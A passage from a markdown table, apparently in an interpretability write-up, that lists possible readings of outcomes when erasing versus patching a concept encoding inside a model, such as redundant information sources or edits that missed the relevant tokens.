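| Yes | No | The encoding can control the answer, but the model has another source of the same information | The eraser left a usable trace, or the patch worked through a dormant pathway |
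| No | Yes | The model needs the concept together with something the patch did not supply | The eraser removed other information or produced abnormal states |
| No | No | The model probably does not use this encoding here | Both edits came too late or missed the relevant tokens, or the measure was too coarse |
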